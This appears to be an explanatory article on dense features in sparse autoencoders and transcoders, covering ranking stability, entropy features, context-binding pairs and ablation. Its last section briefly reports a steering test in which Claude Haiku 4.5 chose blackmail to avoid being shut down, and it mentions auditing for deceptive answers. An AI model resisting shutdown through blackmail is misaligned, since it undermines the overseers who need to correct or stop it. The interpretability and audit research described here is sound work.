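A wider dictionary with the same L0 spreads the same total density over more features. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, shows the expected shift towards lower densities. *Llama Scope* also set a training target that fewer than 2% of features should have a density above 10%. The narrower SAEs, which have 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, always meet this target, because at most 500 features, or 1.5%, can have a density of 10% without exceeding the L0.

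Widening the dictionary does not dilute every kind of feature. When Delisle and Tan doubled the dictionary size for GPT-2 small, the median number of tiles barely changed, from 65 to 64. Halving the number of active features per token reduced it to 35.

### How a broad feature loses its cases

A broad feature can also fall from near the top of the ranking in a wider SAE, because it splits into narrower features or because feature absorption leaves it inactive where a narrower one is active.

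Suppose words starting with S make up 6% of tokens. A small SAE might have one feature for them, with a density of 6%. A larger one might add features for "she", "said" and "some" that together cover 2.5% of tokens, which leaves the broad feature at 3.5%. A very large one might have only features for single words, none above 1%. The language model would use first letters the same way in all three cases.

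Dorrell shows why an ideal SAE with an L1 penalty can't keep both a broad feature and a narrow one that is active only within it. Let z₂ be the narrow feature's activation, m₂ its average over all tokens, and θ the angle between the two decoder directions. At an optimum, −cos θ must lie within the range of

(z₂ − m₂) / m₂

over the tokens where the broad feature is inactive. Take "dog" as the broad feature and "labrador" as the narrow one. Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is inactive too, so z₂ is always 0 and the expression is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means that the two features point the same way and are really one. Splitting and absorption both avoid the conflict, because they make the features mutually exclusive. The absence of a broad feature from a ranking is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the broad concept.

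An SAE can also divide a frequent signal between features that have similar decoder directions but are active in different contexts. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one feature was active on "the" 316 times in their sample, and another on possessives such as "whose" 57 times. The two features were active together only seven times, although their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Among pairs of features with similar directions, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature's positions lay mostly within the other's, a pattern that absorption can produce.

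Near-duplicates of this kind are most common among the features that matter most for a ranking. In the median SAE, the quarter of features with the largest share of activation had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average feature. Counting two such features together rather than separately can change their rank considerably.

### Rewording the prompt

Even with a single SAE, the active features at a given word depend heavily on the surrounding text. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested 27 SAEs from eight models on 1,000 short prompts. They changed each prompt in six ways, kept one phrase the same, and compared the active features at the last token of that phrase. Overlap is the number of features active both before and after the change, divided by the number active at either point.

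| Change | Example | Overlap | Original features that became inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence before the prompt | An office window was closed | 0.38 | 47% |
| Competing task before the prompt | A note to ignore, about bicycles | 0.36 | 49% |
| Added instruction | Restate and answer the request | 0.39 | 45% |
| Format label | "Prompt:" | 0.38 | 48% |
| Punctuation | An extra comma | 0.69 | 19% |
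| Different word | "Olivia" instead of "Maya" | 0.78 | 13% |

Adding a label before the prompt thus changed far more features than replacing the name of the person the prompt was about. Position features should change, since the added text moves the phrase to a later position. But position seems to explain little of the change in the Pythia model. When Mei and Ma blocked attention to the added text, the changes they were tracking shrank to 5–10% of their original size.

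These figures describe all the features active at one token, and Mei and Ma did not report dense features separately. A density over millions of tokens averages over many contexts, so small changes in wording should affect it much less. Such changes are more likely to affect a ranking based on a few hundred prompts in one fixed format. For example, adding a system prompt or a label could change the counts of refusal features at the last token of a prompt.

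### Text unlike the training data

An SAE's features can also relate to each other differently on text unlike its training data. Dorrell used the condition on pairs of features as a test. On web text like its training data, an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small showed no violations among 14 million pairs. It also passed on English Wikipedia, but it failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. It failed again when Dorrell applied it to other layers of the model, with more violations the further the layer was from layer 8.

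The failures show how a label can mislead. One feature responds to French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia it is active very widely, including whenever a grammatical feature for words like "as" is, so its density there would be high, but the label "French loan word" would no longer describe what it responds to. Another feature responds to islands and beaches in web text and to nested indentation in code.

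Passing this test does not show that a ranking is right, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and Dorrell derived it for an idealised SAE. If an SAE fails the test on new text, that is a reason to train another SAE on that text before interpreting the densities. The same caution applies to using a base model's SAE on the model's chat version.

### Checks for a published ranking

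No published ranking seems to have passed all of the following checks. The list for GPT-2 small comes closest to passing one of them, since SAEs of different sizes had the same kinds of feature near the top.

1. **Repeat the training.** Train several SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Report how many of the 50 most frequent features have a match, how much the densities of matched features differ, and the matched share for 50 random features.
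2. **Compare subspaces against chance.** Large subspaces overlap even when they are unrelated. For one group of features in GPT-2 small, Delisle and Tan found an overlap of 0.68 between runs on a scale from 0 to 1, but random subspaces of the same size would score 0.59.
3. **Look for a dominant direction.** State how much of the variance lies on the first principal component, and give the ranking with and without the features aligned with it. Do the same for the first token.
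4. **Vary L0 and width.** Halve and double each of them. A feature that drops out may have split, so check whether narrower features now cover its tokens.
5. **Combine related features.** Give a second ranking that treats antipodal pairs and near-duplicates as single entries, and count a token once if any member of the group is active on it.
6. **Change the text.** Count again on a second corpus, and for chat prompts also with a different wording and format.
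7. **Test the labels on typical activity.** Draw random tokens on which the feature is active, including weak activations, and report how many fit the label.

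## What do frequent features do in the model's computation?

Even a ranking that passed all these checks would show only when each feature is active. An SAE learns features that help it reconstruct activation vectors, and those vectors can contain information that no later layer uses. A feature that represents such information could be active on half of all tokens without affecting any prediction. Der and colleagues point out that even when features look highly relevant to an answer, their activation values alone don't establish that they caused it.

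In an example from Anthropic's May 2026 research notes, two similar features of a cross-layer transcoder are active on the same token when the prompt asks for the colour of grass in one word. Both promote mostly words for green and are most strongly active on code that mentions the colour. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second changes nothing. The second feature mainly feeds later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the prompt asks for the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

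The same notes describe ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to rank that feature first. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only each feature's strongest examples, and 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one feeds. In groups like these, which were designed to be hard, knowing when a feature is active hardly helps to predict its effect.

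Most evidence about dense features in Gemma 2 2B concerns when they are active. Position and word-class features, for example, are named for the text properties their activity correlates with. Sun and colleagues intervened on two classes: entropy features, which seem to regulate the model's confidence, and context-binding features, which seem to follow the current topic.

### Features that regulate confidence

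The singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix W_U ranks the directions of the residual stream by how strongly W_U amplifies them. Moving the final vector one unit along the i-th direction, u_i, moves the list of token scores by a distance σ_i. For the last few directions, σ_i is so small that even a large move barely changes the scores. Earlier research had found that these directions account for a substantial part of the residual stream's length, so Sun and colleagues suspected that SAEs use some dense features to reconstruct that part.

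To find such features, they measured how much of a feature's encoder row w lies along the k directions that W_U amplifies least:

α_k = √(Σ_(j=1..k) (u_(−j) · w)²) / ‖w‖

Here u_(−1) is the direction with the smallest σ. (The formula in the paper adds the components without squaring them, but the text describes α_k as a fraction of the norm, which is the quantity above.)

In the SAE for layer 25, 99.6% of features have an α₁₀ below 0.2. Of the roughly 60 features above that cut-off, 75% are dense, compared with less than 1% of the whole dictionary. These dense features make up 40% of all dense features in the SAE. A feature with an α₁₀ of 0.2 has only 4% of its squared length along the ten directions, but that is about nine times what a random direction in the model's 2,304 dimensions would have.

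The activity of these features is hard to interpret from text. The tokens they promote don't help, because most of them were rare in the model's training data.

#### How a longer vector flattens the prediction

Just before the unembedding, a step called RMSNorm divides the final vector h by its root mean square:

RMSNorm(h) = γ · h / √(mean(h²) + ε)

where γ is a list of learned weights, one per dimension, and ε is a tiny constant. Because of this division, a direction that hardly affects the scores itself can change the model's confidence:

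1. A layer adds a large component along a nearly ignored direction.
2. The vector becomes longer, so RMSNorm divides it by a larger number.
3. All its other components shrink by the same factor, including those that W_U amplifies.
4. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order.
5. The softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, gives a flatter distribution with higher entropy.

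Entropy is −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Suppose the part of the vector that matters for the scores has length 10, and a perpendicular component of length 17.3 along an ignored direction brings the total to 20. With three possible tokens, ablating that component could have these effects:

| Situation | Length used by RMSNorm | Scores | Probabilities | Entropy |
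|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component present | 20 | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.83 |
| Component removed | 10 | 4, 2, 0 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 0.44 |
| Component removed, normalisation frozen | 20 | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.83 |

The last row explains the main control in the experiment. Layer 25 is the last layer, so removing a direction there can affect the prediction only through RMSNorm or directly through W_U. The control freezes the normalisation by dividing by the same number as before the ablation, so any remaining effect must come directly through W_U.

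Sun and colleagues ablated the features with an α₁₀ above 0.3, taking one from each antipodal pair, and compared the effects with those of ablating 50 random features on 10,000 tokens of web text. Ablating some of the aligned features changed the entropy of the model's prediction much more than ablating the random ones did. Feature 14325 had by far the largest effect. Ablating it lowered the entropy, and the effect shrank considerably when they froze the normalisation. The combined activation of feature 14325 and its antipodal partner, 13748, also correlates strongly with the entropy.

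This is probably the best evidence that a dense feature has a definite function, because the weights, the correlation and the intervention all support the same one. That function also explains the high density, since every prediction has some uncertainty. But the evidence covers only one pair. Other aligned features had a negligible effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that they may track something else, such as attention sinks. No attention layer follows layer 25, so an attention-sink signal there could only be left over from earlier computation.

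#### The direct route

Directions that W_U barely amplifies can also affect the prediction without changing the normalisation. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final vector along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values while keeping the normalisation fixed. In ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, these changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, but on average they changed the prediction several times as much.

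The two results are compatible because the distance between score lists counts every token equally, while the prediction depends mostly on a few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%. Let δ be the change in each token's score. Xu compares the squared distance with an approximation of the change in the prediction:

D = Σ δ²

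F = ½ Var_p(δ)

where Var_p is the variance weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Raising the score of "cup" by ε and lowering that of "glass" by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. Doing the same to two very unlikely tokens gives the same D, but F is almost zero. The smallest singular directions turn out to hold a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

The effect that remained in Gemma 2 2B after freezing the normalisation might come through this direct route. But Xu did not test Gemma, and 5% of its dimensions would be about 115 directions, not ten. The effect is also uneven, since in the ten models the prediction changed more than it did under random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents.

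#### Entropy neurons

Researchers first found this mechanism in individual neurons. An MLP expands each token's vector into a longer list of intermediate values, called neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the output, scaled by its value. Entropy neurons have large output weights that point mostly in directions that W_U maps to almost zero.

Such weights alone don't prove that a neuron has this function. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to work without LayerNorm, a close relative of RMSNorm. The usual test on the weights still picked out exactly the same neurons, although these models lack the normalisation through which the neurons supposedly act. For the same reason, a high α₁₀ would be weak evidence about feature 14325 without the frozen-normalisation test.

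*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions. The two sets of neurons overlapped heavily and had similar weights, so the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain why the models differ in confidence. That conclusion may be too strong, because neurons with unchanged weights can still activate to different degrees.

Entropy neurons may affect more than confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), ablating them changed whether models answered from the prompt or from stored knowledge, more than ablating 100 random sets of neurons did. Shrinking all the token scores by the same factor can't change which token scores highest, so if the models always gave their most probable answer, the neurons must also have affected the answers in some other way.

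### One pair of features, many topics

Some dense features in the middle layers stay active over long passages, but the subject varies from text to text. In layer 12, features 7541 and 2009 form an antipodal pair. They seem to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When a language model labelled feature 7541 using five examples from one text, the labels were specific, such as a band or a series of novels. When the five examples came from different texts, the labels were vague, such as "references to specific, named entities".

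Sun and colleagues tested whether such pairs influence what the model writes next:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each feature of the pair was active for at least five tokens in a row.
2. The model continued the text without steering.
3. They removed both features' directions from the last token's activations, added one feature's direction at twice its earlier activation in that text, and had the model continue again. They then did the same with the other feature.
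4. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each continuation was closer to the phrases of one feature, closer to those of the other, or unclear.

If steering only added noise, about half of the flips in the judge's verdict should go towards the intended feature. For several feature pairs, more than three quarters did, including 81.5% for features 15275 and 11449 in layer 13.

The verdicts became much less clear when the judge compared the continuations with phrases from other texts. These are four of the eleven pairs that scored highest in the flip test:

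| Layer | Pair | Unclear with phrases from the same text | Unclear with phrases from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7541 and 2009 | 4.3% | 71.1% |
| 12 | 2291 and 13295 | 2.8% | 76.0% |
| 13 | 12613 and 7655 | 2.8% | 53.1% |
| 14 | 11575 and 2411 | 4.7% | 79.8% |

If feature 2291 tracks the topic, its automatic labels about LaTeX notation and section headings are too narrow and also misdescribe what it does.

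One interpretation is that each pair works like a register, a storage slot with no fixed content. The model would assign one sign to each of two competing ideas in the current text, and the sign would indicate which idea is active. Sun and colleagues call this context binding. A label for such a feature would have to describe its role, because the feature has no constant subject.

Alternatively, each feature could represent a single general property that is hard to name, such as background information as opposed to current events. The background might be facts about a casino in one text and a description of a healthcare system in another, so steering towards "background" would bring up different topics in each. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the steering results fit both interpretations.

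The rise in unclear verdicts is also inconclusive, because a continuation about healthcare will rarely resemble phrases about a casino, whichever direction produced it. A useful comparison would be a pair with a known general meaning, such as formal and informal style. If the judge also found 70% of those continuations unclear, the task's difficulty would explain the high rate.

Rearranging texts could distinguish the two explanations. For example, a researcher could swap the two parts of an article that discusses the casino first and the buyer second. Each feature should stay with the same subject if the features represent a general property, but the features should switch subjects if the model assigns the signs in order of appearance. Only a switch would be strong evidence, because a register might also assign its signs by some other rule.

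### From early layers to the last

The mix of dense features changes with depth. In Gemma 2 2B, word-class features appear mostly in layers 0 to 4, and features for position in a sentence or paragraph appear before layer 10. Context-binding features appear in the middle layers, while features for position in the whole input appear throughout the model. Entropy features and features for the next token's first letter become common just before the output.

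The share of features that are dense is nearly constant from layer 5 until it rises in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4, it jumps briefly at some layers because of word-class features just above the 10% threshold. These jumps don't appear at a threshold of 20%, so Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation in SAE training.

To compare layers without matching individual features, they took the features with a density above 20% in each layer and compared the subspaces these features span. The tool for this is principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each further angle is the smallest one that remains among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

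cos θ_i = the i-th singular value of Q_Aᵀ Q_B

Two planes that meet at a right angle, like a wall and the floor, have angles of 0° and 90° between them, because they share one direction and are perpendicular in the other.

Layers fall into three clusters based on the median angle between their dense subspaces. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ sharply from all earlier ones. Subspaces spanned by 100 random non-dense features had median angles near 90° for every pair of layers, so the clusters are not a general property of SAE features.

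We would expect a stable middle cluster if the model computes some signals once and leaves them in the residual stream for many layers. The cluster doesn't show that all those layers use the signals, because the stream carries a vector forward whether or not anything uses it. A set of angles with a low median can also still include large changes, since up to half of the angles can be above the median. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for other models, so the exact boundaries may be specific to Gemma 2 2B.

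### Do frequent features matter more than rare ones?

The answer depends on whether you count a feature's effect over a whole corpus or only where it is active. If p is a feature's density and e is the average increase in prediction error from ablating it on tokens where it is active, its effect per token of the corpus is

E = p · e

For example, a punctuation feature with a density of 40% and an effect of 0.001 has E = 0.0004. A feature for one person's name, with a density of 0.001% and an effect of 2, has E = 0.00002. The punctuation feature's effect averaged over all predictions is 20 times as large, even though the name feature has 2,000 times the effect where it is active.

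#### Ablation studies

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, ablated single features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B and measured how much the prediction changed. Ablating a frequent feature is a bigger intervention because it removes a longer vector. The median length was 14.76 for the most frequent tenth of features and 3.60 for the rarest tenth. Once Noël divided each effect by the length of the vector removed, frequency no longer predicted the effect.

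Dividing a feature's effect by the length of its contribution to the activations measures how sensitive the model is to the feature's direction. But a frequent feature's larger contribution is part of how much the model relies on it, and the division removes that part. Both figures are worth reporting, especially since the choice between them can reverse a result. For example, the rarest tenth of an SAE's features had less effect than comparable features of a random dictionary before the division, and more effect after it.

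The effect of ablating a feature also depends on the token where it is measured. In Noël's comparison of six SAEs, differences between features explained 17% of the variance in ablation effects, while differences between tokens for the same feature in the same SAE explained 67%. Researchers usually ablate a feature at the token where it is most strongly active. For a feature that is active on 40% of tokens, that token is highly unusual, so researchers may learn little about the feature's normal role from the result.

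Ablation can also exaggerate importance. In the ten models that Delisle and Tan tested, the tiles that together rebuild the dominant direction had 2 to 66 times their share of total importance. The two lowest values were in the Gemma models.

How strongly a feature activates is also a poor guide to its influence on the output. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) ranked about 103 active features per example, once by activation and once by a method that also used gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a feature's activation changed. Only 18% of the top features by activation were also top features by the second method. Masking the lowest-ranked features in either list had almost no effect on performance. Many active features therefore seem unnecessary for any one answer, although some may seem so only because other features carry the same information.

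#### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. These graphs tend to understate the role of frequent features.

Many analyses explain a contrast between two prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They scored each neuron by

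(v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

where v(x) and v(x′) are its values on the two prompts, and m is the difference between the scores of "are" and "is". A neuron with the same value on both prompts scores zero, however much the model needs it. A position or content-word signal would usually be the same for both.

About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly, making this circuit as sparse as those built from SAE features. Arora and colleagues tested this by holding all other neurons at their average values instead of setting them to zero, which preserved any steady signal that the model needs for every sentence. The 200 neurons therefore explain which verb the model chooses, but not everything it needs to make that choice.

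The other reason is that these graphs hold normalisation fixed. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes how transcoder graphs treat attention patterns and LayerNorm denominators as constants, which keeps all the remaining effects linear. Arora and colleagues also freeze RMSNorm when they score neurons. An entropy feature works mainly by changing the normalisation denominator, so these graphs can show only its weak direct effect.

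#### Frequent features that match single neurons

Fairly frequent features are common in attribution graphs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 transcoders, each covering one model's MLPs layer by layer, for "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match a single neuron. On average, these features are active more than ten times as often as the others. In the late layers, they account for over half of all feature activity. In the last third of layers, they make up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one.

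Neuron features seem to be common in the graphs mainly because they are active so often, not because they matter more each time they are active. In Gemma 3 4B, they make up 56% to 61% of the late-layer nodes whether the graph keeps the 10 or the 100 most influential features per token. If they had more influence than other active features, their share should be higher in the smaller graph.

Neuron features account for most of how well a transcoder matches the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder with the MLP using their Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and for its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for all other features. The neuron features were also the most likely to reappear after training with a different seed.

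Some transcoder features carry signals that also appear among dense SAE features. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, eight transcoder features are each most active at a particular character position within a line, and this position information helps to predict line breaks. Seven of them follow the activity of a single neuron. In these cases the position signal is part of the model's own computation, although the transcoder affects how often it seems to occur. In layer 22, features that matched a neuron were typically active about a third as often as that neuron.

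A feature can be important without being active often overall. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the neuron features for arithmetic reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, but these features would play little role in processing a recipe or a news report.

### Boring features and basic functions

In notes from June 2026, Anthropic researchers who audit models for unsafe behaviour complained about "boring" features. Auditors want features that distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones, and a comma feature is active in both. In one test, Anthropic steered Claude Haiku 4.5 with several features related to desperation, and only one made the model choose blackmail to avoid being shut down.

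Sun and colleagues, by contrast, want to understand dense features because they may be evidence of "fundamental mechanisms" that the model uses all the time. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a feature can be necessary for writing any sentence and still be useless for finding out why the model wrote a harmful one. The comma and newline features near the top of Anthropic's list for Claude 3.5 Haiku are probably examples.

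Excluding entropy features is harder to justify, because a model's uncertainty can matter a great deal in an audit, for instance when the model states a guess as a fact. In their search for personality traits, Der and colleagues used a 20% density limit, which removes features regardless of their function. In an audit of overconfident answers, the same limit could remove the most direct measure of the model's confidence before anyone examined it.
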